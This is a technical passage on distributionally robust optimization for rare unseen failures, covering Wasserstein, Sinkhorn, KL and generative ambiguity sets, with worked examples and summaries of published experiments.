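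## Reaching unseen cases by moving the data: Wasserstein balls

A *Wasserstein ball* contains the distributions that a developer can get by moving recorded cases to new places, provided the moves are short enough on average. Some of these distributions can give weight to F even if nobody has listed F, but moving weight to a far-fetched case uses more of the radius than moving the same weight to a nearby one. The developer has to define the distance between any two cases, and that choice largely determines how much weight F can get.

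### Moving probability mass

The *ground distance* d(z, z′) measures how different two cases are. Moving probability p from z to z′ costs p · d(z, z′)ᵐ, where m is the *order*, a number of at least 1. The Wasserstein distance of order m is the m-th root of the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other:

W_m(P, Q) = [ min Σ (probability moved from z to z′) · d(z, z′)ᵐ ]^(1/m)

Suppose four recorded cases lie at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, each with probability 0.25, and the last one is moved from 3 to 7. The Wasserstein distance between the original and the new distribution is 0.25 · 4 = 1 for order 1 and √(0.25 · 16) = 2 for order 2. As the order m grows, the distance approaches 4, the length of the longest move, so a high order discourages long moves even when they carry very little probability.

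Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show why the distance between cases matters. In their example, a poor camera loses some contrast, which shifts both dark and bright pixels toward grey. They compare the photograph's brightness histogram with those of the true image and an image far too dark to be useful. By KL divergence, the dark image is closer (2.33) than the true one (5.05), so any KL ball around the observed histogram that includes the true image also includes the dark one. By Wasserstein distance, the true image is closer, at 30.7 against 84.0. KL divergence compares the share of pixels at each brightness level separately, without accounting for the fact that level 100 is close to level 101.

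### The dual and the worst-case distribution

As with divergence balls, a dual formula replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number λ:

worst-case expected loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λrᵐ + (1/n) Σ max over z of ( ℓ(θ, z) − λ · d(z, zᵢ)ᵐ ) ]

The number λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes distance. For each recorded case zᵢ, the formula takes the highest value, over all cases z, of the loss at z minus the penalty for moving from zᵢ to z. If no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, the formula uses the recorded loss at zᵢ. Gao and Kleywegt proved this formula, as did Blanchet and Murthy (2016) in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, which allows penalties that are not proportional to a power of a distance.

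Suppose that in the worked example F lies at distance 5 from every recorded interaction, that 5% of these interactions have loss 1 and the rest loss 0, and that no other move raises the loss. With m = 1 and r = 0.01, the best λ is 100/5 = 20. Moving a case from loss 0 to F then raises the loss by 100 and incurs a penalty of 20 · 5 = 100. The formula gives 20 · 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.25. The 10,000 interactions can move a total distance of 10,000 · 0.01 = 100, which is enough to carry 20 of them to F.

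Gao and Kleywegt prove that, whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which at most one recorded case splits its probability between two places. Every other case keeps its full probability 1/n and either stays where it is or moves to one new place. The split uses up whatever remains of the budget. With m = 2 in the example, the budget is 10,000 · 0.01² = 1 and moving a whole interaction to F would use 25, so the worst-case distribution moves 4% of one interaction's probability to F.

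A worst-case distribution may not exist if the loss has no upper limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) constructs distributions that move an ever smaller probability ever farther away while staying inside the ball, and the expected loss grows without limit. According to Blanchet and Murthy, the worst-case value is infinite at every positive radius if the loss grows faster than the transport cost. The developer can cap the loss, as for the likelihood ball, or raise the order of the Wasserstein distance until the transport cost grows at least as fast as the loss.

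### The worst-case probability of a failure

Sometimes a developer only wants to know how probable a failure could be. Let A be the set of failures. Blanchet and Murthy show that the highest probability of A under any distribution in the ball equals the reference probability of an enlarged set, which includes every case within a certain distance of A. The ball's radius determines that distance.

For a sample, the worst case first moves the recorded cases nearest to the failure set A. Suppose ten recorded prompts lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on from the nearest failure, and the ball has order 1 and radius 0.05. The total distance the prompts can move is 10 · 0.05 = 0.5. Moving the two nearest prompts uses 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to move half the weight of the third. The worst-case failure probability is 2.5/10, or 25%, although none of the ten prompts failed. The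 enlarged region extends to distance 0.4 from A and includes the third prompt at half weight.

Two samples of the same size with no failures have the same zero-failure bound, but under this result the one with more cases close to failure has the higher worst-case failure probability. That difference is justified only if closeness in the chosen distance really makes failure more likely, which a sample with no failures can't establish.

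### How much probability can reach F

Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, point out that a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give positive probability to any case, provided all ground distances are finite. This holds for every finite order. What matters for training is how much probability can get there. If every recorded case is at least d away from F, putting probability p on F costs at least p · dᵐ. The total cannot exceed rᵐ, so

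p ≤ (r/d)ᵐ

| Distance from the data to F | Most probability on F, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The table uses r = 0.01. For finite orders, the limit falls only as a power of the distance, so the worst case can have a much heavier tail than the data.

At distance 5, order 1 gives F up to 200 times its true probability of 10⁻⁵, while order 2 gives it less than half. This is how the current model compares with the one that handles F safely:

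| Objective | Current model | Model that is safe on F |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Wasserstein ball, m = 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0500 |
| Wasserstein ball, m = 2 | 0.0504 | 0.0500 |
| Wasserstein ball, m = ∞ | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| True expected loss | 0.0510 | 0.0500 |

The safer model has the lower worst-case value under both finite orders, but the size of the difference matters when safety raises the average loss. Training with order 2 would reject the worthwhile safeguard that prevents F but adds 0.0005 to the average loss, because removing F lowers the worst-case value by only 0.0004. Training with order 1 would accept it, but would also accept a safeguard that added 0.1 to the average loss, a hundred times as much as F adds.

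Order 2 has a further weakness when the loss rises smoothly around the recorded cases. Very short moves use almost none of the budget when distance is squared, so the worst case shifts every interaction slightly before it sends anything far. Suppose the loss rises by g per unit of distance around each interaction. Once every interaction has moved by 0.01, moving them a little farther raises the loss by g/(2 · 0.01) = 50g per unit of budget, while a move to F raises it by 100/25 = 4. If g is above 0.08, the worst case uses the whole budget on small moves and gives F no weight. With order 1, F keeps its weight until g exceeds 20.

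### Adversarial training as the limit

As m grows, the ball comes to restrict the length of every single move. At m = ∞, each recorded case can go anywhere within distance r and nowhere else, and the objective becomes

(1/n) Σ max over z with d(z, zᵢ) ≤ r of ℓ(θ, z)

This is *adversarial training*. In the usual version for images, the developer changes a training picture's pixels in small steps that raise the loss, stops at distance r, and updates the model on the altered picture. This can help against failures just beyond the recorded cases, but a radius of 0.01 is too small to reach F, which is at distance 5. A radius of 5 would let all 10,000 interactions move to F, and the worst-case value would be 100.

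In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that infinite order limits the change to each example, while finite orders limit the average change. They also find that both kinds of training suffer from *robust overfitting*, in which robustness on test data starts to get worse as training continues, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

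A ball of finite order includes F, but the training code still has to find it. The maximum in the dual is over all cases, whereas code that climbs the loss in small steps finds only a nearby peak. In the worked example, F is an isolated spike, so the loss around the recorded interactions doesn't indicate where it is. The code would then compute the same objective for both models, as if the ball excluded F.

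### Comparisons with divergence balls

Gao and Kleywegt compare the worst-case distributions in a Wasserstein ball and a likelihood ball, which they call the Burg entropy ball, for a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing demand. Demand is a whole number from 0 to 100, and each unit of unsold stock or unmet demand costs 1. They drew 50 or 500 past demands from a known distribution and set each radius so that the ball would contain that distribution with at least 95% probability.

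When demand was centred on 50, the Wasserstein worst case had two smooth humps, at low and high demand. The likelihood ball's worst case had a large spike at 100, especially with 50 observations. That spike is at the edge of the event set, so it would move if the newsvendor had assumed a maximum demand of 200. When demand was usually low with a long upper tail, the Wasserstein worst case kept a heavy but plausible tail, and the likelihood ball again produced spikes at the boundary.

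These results favour Wasserstein balls when extreme cases are a by-product of a loosely drawn event set. But F is a real failure that may lie as far from the data as a demand of 100 does from ordinary sales, so the distance that removes the spike can remove F too.

Subramanyam and colleagues study rare failures. In their small example, a planner chooses the capacity of the links in a supply network before knowing which of three intermediate nodes will fail. If a node fails, its links are useless, and every unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. The best plan gives every link a capacity of 100 units. Choosing the plan with the lowest average cost over past records required at least 1,000 records to come within 5% of the best achievable cost, because smaller samples often contained too few failures.

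They then used a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.001, with the number of nodes whose status differs as the ground distance. If the record contains no failures, a distribution in this ball can assign a probability of up to 0.1% to the failure of one node, or up to 0.033% to the failure of all three. The resulting plans were much better than those based on the average, and they varied less from sample to sample. On larger power and network design problems, the method improved on averaging and on classical robust optimization by up to 20%.

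The result depended on the ground distance. Setting the distance between any two different states to 1 turns the Wasserstein distance into total variation, and the plans were then never better than averaging at any radius. With this distance, the worst case puts all its extra probability on the failure of the whole network, where no capacity helps, so the planner has no reason to build any. The same could happen to a chat model if some bizarre prompt produced a high loss whatever the model replied.

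### Choosing the ground distance

Subramanyam and colleagues want a ground distance under which nearby cases have similar probabilities and rarer cases lie farther from a normal case. Counting failed nodes roughly satisfies both conditions, but no common distance for images or text fully does.

In pixel distance, a picture with imperceptible noise added is close to the original. The same picture shifted sideways by one pixel can be far away, although its content is the same, and a different scene is usually farther still. A ball in pixel distance therefore mostly covers noisy versions of the original.

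If distance is the number of words changed, "delete the customer database" is at distance 1 from "archive the customer database", which is useful if deletion is the failure. But adding a hidden instruction of 30 words takes 30 insertions. At r = 0.01 and order 1, a document with that instruction could get a probability of at most about 0.01/30 ≈ 0.00033, even if every recorded document were otherwise identical to it.

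Embeddings, the vectors that a network uses to represent its inputs, can put requests with similar meanings close together even when their wording differs. But most points between embeddings correspond to no actual text, so the developer may find a vector with a high loss and have no prompt to test. An odd string of characters that triggers a failure may also barely change the embedding. Measuring distances in a generative model's latent space, the space of its internal inputs, avoids the problem of points with no matching text because the model turns each point into a case.

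The ground distance must also cover changes in the right answer. For the agent that scores an action as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, a hidden instruction means x₂ = 10 and a right score of 10, while every recorded case has x₂ = 0. A common shortcut lets the ball move the inputs but keeps each example's recorded right score, so the ball includes cases with x₂ = 10 and right scores of 0 or 1 instead of 10. The recorded losses don't depend on θ₂, and any non-zero θ₂ lets changes in x₂ raise the worst-case loss, so training keeps θ₂ at 0. The agent's loss on the real hidden instruction stays at 100, and the shortcut has made the failure harder to fix. Having a judge grade the new reply, instead of reusing the recorded score, avoids this problem.

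A single distance may also be too crude. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a version of the dual for several transport costs at once, each with its own budget. A developer could use this to allow large changes in wording but only small changes in the tools an agent has.

A simple test is to leave known failures out of the data and measure how far each is from the nearest recorded interaction. If ordinary new interactions are typically at distance 1 and the failures are at 5, the formula (r/d)ᵐ bounds the probability that distributions in the ball can place on the failures. If the failures are at 500, the developer needs a different distance function or a different method.

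### Choosing the radius

The best-known guarantee uses a ball large enough to contain the true distribution P with high probability. If cases vary in D dimensions, with D above 2, the radius must be about n^(−1/D). With 10,000 interactions and D = 10, that is about 0.4, ignoring constants. It is this large because 10,000 points leave wide gaps in ten dimensions, and turning the sample into P means moving nearly all its probability into those gaps. Halving the radius would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data.

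P itself uses this budget on many short moves, but the worst-case distribution can use all of it to move probability onto F. With order 1 and F at distance 5, the ball allows a failure probability as high as 0.4/5, or 8%. That is about 270 times the 0.03% limit from the clean sample.

The radius formula in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) also has constants that depend on how quickly extreme cases become improbable under P, which a clean sample cannot show. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that such radii can be far too cautious, and that a ball whose radius is chosen by rule of thumb is not guaranteed to contain P.

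Subramanyam and colleagues give a formula for the radius that has no unknown constants when the set of events is finite. For ten possible kinds of case, none more than 5 apart, and 10,000 interactions, the radius is about 0.34 at 95% confidence. A ball of that size allows a failure probability of 7%. A likelihood ball with the same guarantee has a radius of 0.0095 and allows a failure probability of about 0.95%.

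A developer who only wants to bound the expected loss can use a much smaller radius. Liu and colleagues explain in their work on smoothed divergences that such a bound can hold with a radius of order n^(−1/2), here 0.01, even though the ball doesn't contain P. The bound usually requires limits on the complexity of the set of candidate models. It covers only the mean, not CVaR at level 10⁻⁴ or the probability of F. With this radius, the ball of order 1 happens to allow F more than its true probability if F is at distance 5, but only 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true value, if F is at distance 5,000.

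Many developers choose the radius by *cross-validation*, which trains on part of the data with several radii and keeps the one that does best on the rest. This can improve performance on ordinary cases, but the held-out data doesn't contain F either, so a larger radius that prevented F but did slightly worse elsewhere would lose to a smaller one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) tracks three radii as the sample grows: the cross-validated one, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one whose worst-case value bounds the test loss in 95% of trials. A developer who reports a cross-validated radius can't assume it has the third radius's guarantee.

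The developer can also choose the radius from the failure probability they want to cover. If F lies at distance 5, allowing it a probability up to the zero-failure bound of 0.0003 takes a radius of 0.0015 with order 1 or 0.087 with order 2. This assumes that the distance to F is about right, and the radius protects less against failures farther away.

### What the ball does to simple models

For a linear loss, a Wasserstein ball of order 1 has a very simple effect. Moving a case by distance r in the steepest direction raises the loss by r times the size of the slope, wherever the case started. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case expected loss is

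average training loss + r · (norm of the parameters)

where the choice of ground distance determines which norm. The ball is then ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters, a standard form of *regularisation*. For a class of quadratic problems, *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) similarly finds that the ball adds r times the identity matrix to the matrix estimated from the data.

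For other losses, a ball of order 1 raises the average by at most r times the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance between any two cases. In the worked example, this bound is 0.01 · 100/5 = 0.2, the same as the increase calculated above. Two models with the same average and the same steepest rise can therefore have very similar objectives, even if one fails in a single place and the other in many.

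The penalty makes a simple model less sensitive to changes in its input, which often helps on new data. But it carries no information about what F looks like or how the model should behave there. If the safe response to F requires a strong reaction to an unusual input, as with the hidden instruction, the penalty discourages that reaction.

### Sinkhorn balls

The worst-case distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a sample of n points is concentrated on at most n + 1 points, which is unrealistic for quantities that vary continuously. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* that this makes designs too pessimistic. They use a *Sinkhorn ball*, which adds an entropy term that penalises distributions concentrated on a few points, and prove a finite-sample guarantee for it.

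A Sinkhorn ball needs two further ingredients. One is a reference distribution ν over the places to which a case may move. The other is a smoothing strength ε. Around each recorded case zᵢ, the method gives each candidate z a weight proportional to ν(z) · exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε). In the dual, the maximum over z becomes a soft maximum:

λε · ln( average of exp( ℓ(θ, z)/(λε) ) over z drawn with these weights )

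This quantity approaches the ordinary maximum as ε goes to 0. The developer can estimate the quantity by sampling candidates, without searching for the highest loss.

However, sampling can easily miss rare failures. Suppose ν gives F probability 10⁻⁵, F is at distance 5, all other candidates are at distance 1, and ε = 1. The weights then multiply F's probability by e⁻⁴, to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per draw. Ten passes through 10,000 interactions, with eight draws per interaction each time, make 800,000 draws and give F about a 14% chance of appearing at least once. If ν gives F no probability, F can never appear.

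A developer can therefore add outside knowledge through the reference distribution ν. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) recommends Sinkhorn balls for control problems with few noise samples because engineers can use ν to express what they already know. A safety team that suspects hidden instructions are a danger could choose a ν that puts a tenth of its probability on documents containing them. *Beyond Empirical Support* (2026) uses a Sinkhorn ball in a latent space to generate outliers beyond the recorded data.

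*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) computes both the robust decision and the worst-case distribution. Most earlier methods work with the dual and produce the worst-case distribution only indirectly. A developer can inspect the worst cases and use them as stress tests, which is a good way to find out if ν or the ground distance is unreasonable.

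### Combining transport with KL

The likelihood ball can put a little probability on F however far F is from the data, but its guarantee fails for a model that has memorised its data. Liu and colleagues fix this with a *smoothed* KL ball. They first let the recorded cases move a short distance, then include every distribution within a KL radius γ of the result, using the order of arguments in the KL divergence that permits unseen cases. The short moves turn a memorised prompt into slightly different prompts, where the model's loss is no longer close to 0. The KL step still allows F as much probability as a likelihood ball of radius γ does.

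Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), discussed above, train image classifiers on a ball of the same form and report much less robust overfitting than with a Wasserstein ball alone. Their proof that the ball contains P requires γ to exceed a quantity proportional to the number of small regions needed to cover the space of possible images, divided by n. They argue that this number is manageable because images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But splitting each of 26 dimensions into just two parts gives 67 million regions, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The proof would then require γ above 1,000, which allows nearly all the probability to be placed on the worst image. The proof therefore doesn't cover practical values of γ, where the evidence for the method is its test results.

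*On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines transport with the other KL order to fix overbuilding in power-system planning. In its small example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5 or 2 on ordinary days, and a recorded extreme event with probability 1% raises it to 4. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.15 allows probability 0.075 to move from demand 2 to demand 4, which raises the event's probability to 8.5%. Each unit of extra capacity costs 0.4 and saves 9 during the event, so it is worth building once the event's probability exceeds about 4.4%. The planner therefore builds 1.5 units of extra capacity, the most the example allows, instead of 0.5.

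Shen and colleagues add a KL term that penalises large relative changes in probability. With their settings, the event's worst-case probability falls to 4.79%. They prove that the term also confines the ball to recorded cases. If the sample had missed the extreme event, its worst-case probability would still have been 7.5% under the plain Wasserstein ball, but zero under the new one. Their method suits a planner who already has every important event on record, possibly with the wrong frequency, but it is unsuitable for F.

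### Signs of a badly chosen ball

For each known failure left out of the data, the developer can first compute (r/d)ᵐ and multiply it by the loss from that failure. If the result is much smaller than the loss that any realistic safeguard would add, training will not produce a safeguard against the failure. If (r/d)ᵐ is far above 3/n for a failure that the judge would have recognised, the ball allows a rate that the clean sample has practically ruled out.

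Developers can also test the objective by changing the loss cap. In the worked example with order 1, raising the loss on F from 100 to 1,000 raises the ball's addition to the average from 0.2 to 2. When the objective follows the cap this closely, one distant case determines it, and the developer should check that the case is realistic and that the model can do better on it. An objective that doesn't change with the cap probably gives no weight to severe failures.

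The developer should also read a sample of the moved cases:

- If they are almost identical to the recorded ones, the ball is working like adversarial training with a small radius.
- If they are nonsense, the ground distance treats impossible cases as close to real ones.
- If the right answer has changed but the recorded one is still attached, training teaches the wrong behaviour.

A search that is too weak can miss the failures in a well-chosen ball. Rerunning the search with ten times as many steps and new starting points, including known failures, should barely change the worst-case value. If the value rises sharply, the earlier training runs were minimising an underestimate of it.

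If the model starts refusing harmless requests during training, the radius may be too large or the ball may include far-fetched cases. If robust loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on held-out data, this indicates robust overfitting, and stopping earlier may help.

The most direct test compares the current model with a copy fine-tuned on one withheld failure until it behaves safely in that case. The developer computes the worst-case value for both models without adding the failure to the data. Their average recorded loss should be nearly the same. If the worst-case value isn't lower for the fine-tuned copy, either the ball gives that failure too little weight or the search didn't find it.

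## Reaching unseen cases with a generative model

A Wasserstein ball covers F only if the developer can define a distance that puts F near the recorded cases, which is hard to do for conversations. Another option is a *generative model*, or generator, which produces new cases itself, such as a language model that writes user requests or a network that draws images. The developer fits a generator to the recorded interactions, or starts from one with broader training, and then lets an *adversary* adjust it until it produces the cases on which the current model does worst. A constraint keeps the adversary's distribution close to the data, and all the distributions that satisfy this constraint form a *generative ambiguity set*. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026), a tutorial for operations researchers, describes the goal as scenarios that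 are bad for the decision but still plausible.

### How much probability the adversary can give F

Let G be the generator's distribution, and let g be the probability that a case from G falls in the failure region, which contains every version of F. Suppose the adversary can use any distribution Q with KL(Q‖G) at most r. This order of KL only lets Q reweight cases that G can produce. The cheapest way to raise the region's probability from g to q is to multiply the probability of every case inside it by q/g and of every case outside it by (1 − q)/(1 − g). The divergence is then

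q ln(q/g) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − g))

For g = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.20, the first term is 0.2 · ln 200,000 = 2.44 and the second is −0.18, so their sum is 2.26. A budget of 2.3 therefore lets the adversary raise F from one case in a million to about one in five.

| Probability g of F under the generator | Most probability on F, r = 2.3 | Most probability on F, r = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
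| 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.13 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.095 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as g is above zero, its size affects the limit much less than the budget does. At r = 2.3, cutting g by a factor of ten million, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², lowers the limit by less than a factor of three.

In the worked example, with 5% of ordinary cases at loss 1 and g = 10⁻⁶, a budget of 2.3 gives the current model a worst-case expected loss of about 20.3. The model that handles F safely gets 0.89, so the objective strongly favours the safe model. But the worst case gives F a probability of 0.20, nearly 700 times the zero-failure bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from 10,000 clean interactions. Training on this objective would therefore prevent F at almost any loss of usefulness. A budget of about 0.0014 would match the bound.

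These limits assume that the adversary finds the worst distribution in the ball. In practice it usually learns from the cases it draws, and at g = 10⁻⁶ a run of 100,000 draws has only a 10% chance of including F. Until it draws F, the adversary can move toward it only if the loss rises gradually along the way.

So it matters whether a generator fitted to failure-free data gives F any probability. Fitting by maximum likelihood raises the probability of the recorded cases, and any probability given to F is taken from them. If g is still positive after fitting, that is due to the generator's design or earlier training, because the sample contains no evidence for F. Language models give every string of words a positive probability, so g is never exactly 0 for text, but it can be too small to be useful. If the generator gives each word probability 10⁻⁴, one exact wording of a 30-word hidden instruction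 has probability 10⁻¹²⁰. By the formula, the adversary could still raise this to 0.0085 at r = 2.3, but no feasible number of draws from the generator would produce that wording.

A developer can set a lower bound on g by mixing two generators. Suppose a language model with broad pretraining produces a document with hidden instructions once in 10,000 draws, and a copy fine-tuned on the recorded interactions almost never does. If 1% of draws come from the broad model, g is at least 10⁻⁶. The other 99% still resemble the recorded interactions.

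### A generative adversary with real training examples

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, introduced *parametric DRO*, or P-DRO. They tested it on text classification, with a small language model as the adversary. It gives a probability to every pair of a sentence x and a label y. On paper, the classifier minimises its expected loss on the adversary's distribution, which would mean training on sentences that the adversary writes. They decided against this because the classifier would have no other source of training, so unrealistic sentences or wrong labels would spoil it. Their procedure instead works like this:

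1. Fit a language model q₀ to the training data and start the adversary q as a copy of it.
2. Draw a batch of real training examples and compute the classifier's loss on each.
3. Update the classifier on these examples, giving each one the weight q(x, y)/q₀(x, y).
4. Update the adversary so that it gives more probability to the same real examples, each in proportion to exp(loss/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly high losses count.
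5. Repeat from step 2.

Neither the classifier nor the adversary trains on generated sentences. Even if the adversary gave F a probability of 0.20, the classifier would not train on F, and only the weights on the real examples would change. P-DRO therefore can't distinguish the current model in the worked example from the one that is safe on F.

P-DRO does help with rare groups that are in the data. Michel and colleagues added the words "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones in a set of movie reviews. A model trained on average loss learned to rely on these words, and its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 2%. An ordinary KL ball reached 28%, P-DRO 35%, and a method given the groups in advance 68%. Average accuracy was 95% with average-loss training and 84% with P-DRO.

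Training a generator against a classifier is also unstable. In a small two-dimensional test, the version without a constraint on the adversary diverged in every run. With a KL constraint, worst-group accuracy varied by about 9 percentage points between runs, and the update in step 4 reduced this variation to 1.3 points. When choosing which version of the classifier to keep, the method discards any adversary whose estimated KL divergence is above ln 10 (the budget of 2.3 in the table).

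The follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022), drops the generator. A second network, similar in form to the classifier, weights each training example, and the code rescales the weights to add up to 1 within each batch. The method, RP-DRO, explicitly assumes that every distribution in the ambiguity set has its support inside the data. It raised worst-group accuracy on the movie reviews to 51%, and on a dataset of abusive tweets to 54%, compared with 20% for average-loss training.

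Training is less sensitive to mislabelled data when a network assigns the weights than when they are set to the exact worst case. When Michel and colleagues gave 10% of the training reviews random labels, the accuracy of ordinary KL, chi-squared and CVaR training fell by about 20 points, while that of RP-DRO fell by about 5. They suggest that the network has trouble singling out individual wrong labels and learns systematic patterns of error instead. This makes RP-DRO a good choice for a developer with noisy data and known weak spots, but like CVaR, it cannot reach F.

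### Wasserstein balls in latent space

For a robot, an unseen case might be a mug with an unusually small opening. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presents DRAGEN, a method that generates such cases and trains on them. DRAGEN uses an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses each case into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds the case from that vector. It measures the ground distance for its Wasserstein ball in the space of these vectors, called the *latent space*.

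DRAGEN trains a second network to predict the robot's cost from the latent vector, and limits how steeply the prediction can change. Objects that are about equally hard to grasp then tend to lie close together in the latent space. The method starts from the vector of a recorded object and moves toward higher predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far from the start. It decodes the result into a new object, runs the robot on it in a simulator to get the true cost, and adds the object to the training data. It then retrains the robot's policy and the autoencoder, and repeats the cycle 30 times.

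DRAGEN therefore avoids two weaknesses of simpler Wasserstein balls: points that match no actual case, and new cases that keep an old score.

In the grasping test, Ren and Majumdar trained on 255 simulated objects and then ran three policies per method on a real robot arm with 40 household objects. The DRAGEN policies succeeded on 95% to 97.5% of the objects. Policies trained without extra objects succeeded on 82.5% to 85%, and policies trained on objects assembled from random shapes succeeded on 90%. In a separate task, a pendulum with a camera, they replaced the moves in latent space that raise the cost with random moves. The advantage over ordinary data augmentation disappeared, so much of that advantage came from the search for hard cases.

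DRAGEN can only vary features that the autoencoder has learned from its data, a limitation that Ren and Majumdar acknowledge. The agent's recorded cases vary in the amount of data to delete, x₁, but contain no hidden instructions, so x₂ is always 0. A linear autoencoder fitted to these cases would have one direction, along x₁. Climbing in that direction could produce the deletion of a whole database, but every decoded case would have x₂ = 0, so DRAGEN could not reach the hidden-instruction failure at any radius.

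### Constraining the generator's reconstruction loss

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) presents *GAS-DRO*, in which the adversary directly controls the generator's parameters φ. The generator can be a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove random noise from data step by step and creates new cases by starting from pure noise, or a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can generate cases from random latent vectors. Both have a *reconstruction loss* J(φ), which measures how badly the generator restores real data after adding noise or compressing it. The ambiguity set contains every distribution the generator can produce with parameters for which J(φ) is at most a budget ε.

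They prove that

KL(P₀‖P_φ) ≤ J(φ, P₀) + R + C

where P₀ is the data distribution and P_φ the generator's distribution. R measures how well the generator's starting noise matches the end of the noising process, and C does not depend on φ. This is the order of KL that the likelihood ball uses, so the generator can give probability to cases that P₀ excludes. An earlier version by Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, uses the same argument for diffusion models only.

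In each round of training, the adversary generates cases, measures the current model's loss on each, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-loss cases more probable. A penalty on J grows when J exceeds ε and shrinks otherwise. The method then updates the model on a dataset sampled from the resulting worst-case generator. Unlike in P-DRO, the model trains on newly generated cases rather than recorded ones.

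In principle, the starting probability g matters less here than in the KL ball around G. Moving a small probability q onto F adds about the same reconstruction loss whether g was 10⁻⁶ or 0. But the adversary learns from its own samples, so a failure that the fitted generator never produces will probably not enter the search. In their experiments, Wen and Yang narrow the search further by adjusting only the last 15 of the diffusion model's 500 denoising steps, which saves computing time. Diffusion models generally settle the overall form of a case in the early steps and its details in the late ones, so the adversary mostly varies the details.

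### The electricity experiment

Wen and Yang tested GAS-DRO on forecasts of the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity, based on hourly records. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024. The 14 test sets, with 312 sequences each, came from California in earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom between 2021 and 2024. Every method used the same small forecasting network.

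| Training method | Mean squared error, average of 14 test sets | Mean squared error, worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
| Wasserstein ball | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Ordinary training with added diffusion-generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 |
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on all 14 sets. However, ordinary training with added generated data achieved 62% of the improvement, so most of the gain may come from more varied data and the rest from the worst-case search. GAS-DRO took 1,897 seconds to train, compared with 143 for ordinary training and 149 for the KL ball. A version with a variational autoencoder took 494 seconds and did almost as well, with an average error of 0.0168.

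This is good evidence of robustness to moderate shifts, such as a new region or year, but it is not evidence about catastrophes. The test sets together contain 4,368 sequences, so a failure with F's probability of 10⁻⁵ would have about a 4% chance of appearing in them. The experiments also didn't include planted rare failures to test whether the adversary would find them.

Choosing ε on validation data has the same weakness as cross-validating a Wasserstein radius, which is that the data don't contain F. Wen and Yang picked ε = 0.015 for its average performance on validation datasets, and the error on the shifted datasets was lowest near the same value. Smaller values kept the generated cases too close to the training data, and larger ones trained the forecaster on irrelevant cases.

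They found a smaller advantage on handwritten digits, where average accuracy across the original and distorted test sets was 71.5% for GAS-DRO, 68.3% for DRAGEN and 62.0% for ordinary training. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses the same kind of diffusion ambiguity set to predict the workload of language-model servers. Underestimating demand degrades service, while overestimating it only wastes money, so the training loss measures how bad the resulting decision is instead of the size of the forecasting error.

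### Flows and black-box generators

Some methods keep the Wasserstein ball and use a generative network only to represent the worst-case distribution within it. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) introduces FlowDRO, which trains a chain of neural networks to move the data distribution step by step to a worse one. Each step is invertible, and the developer can draw as many cases as needed from the resulting smooth distribution.

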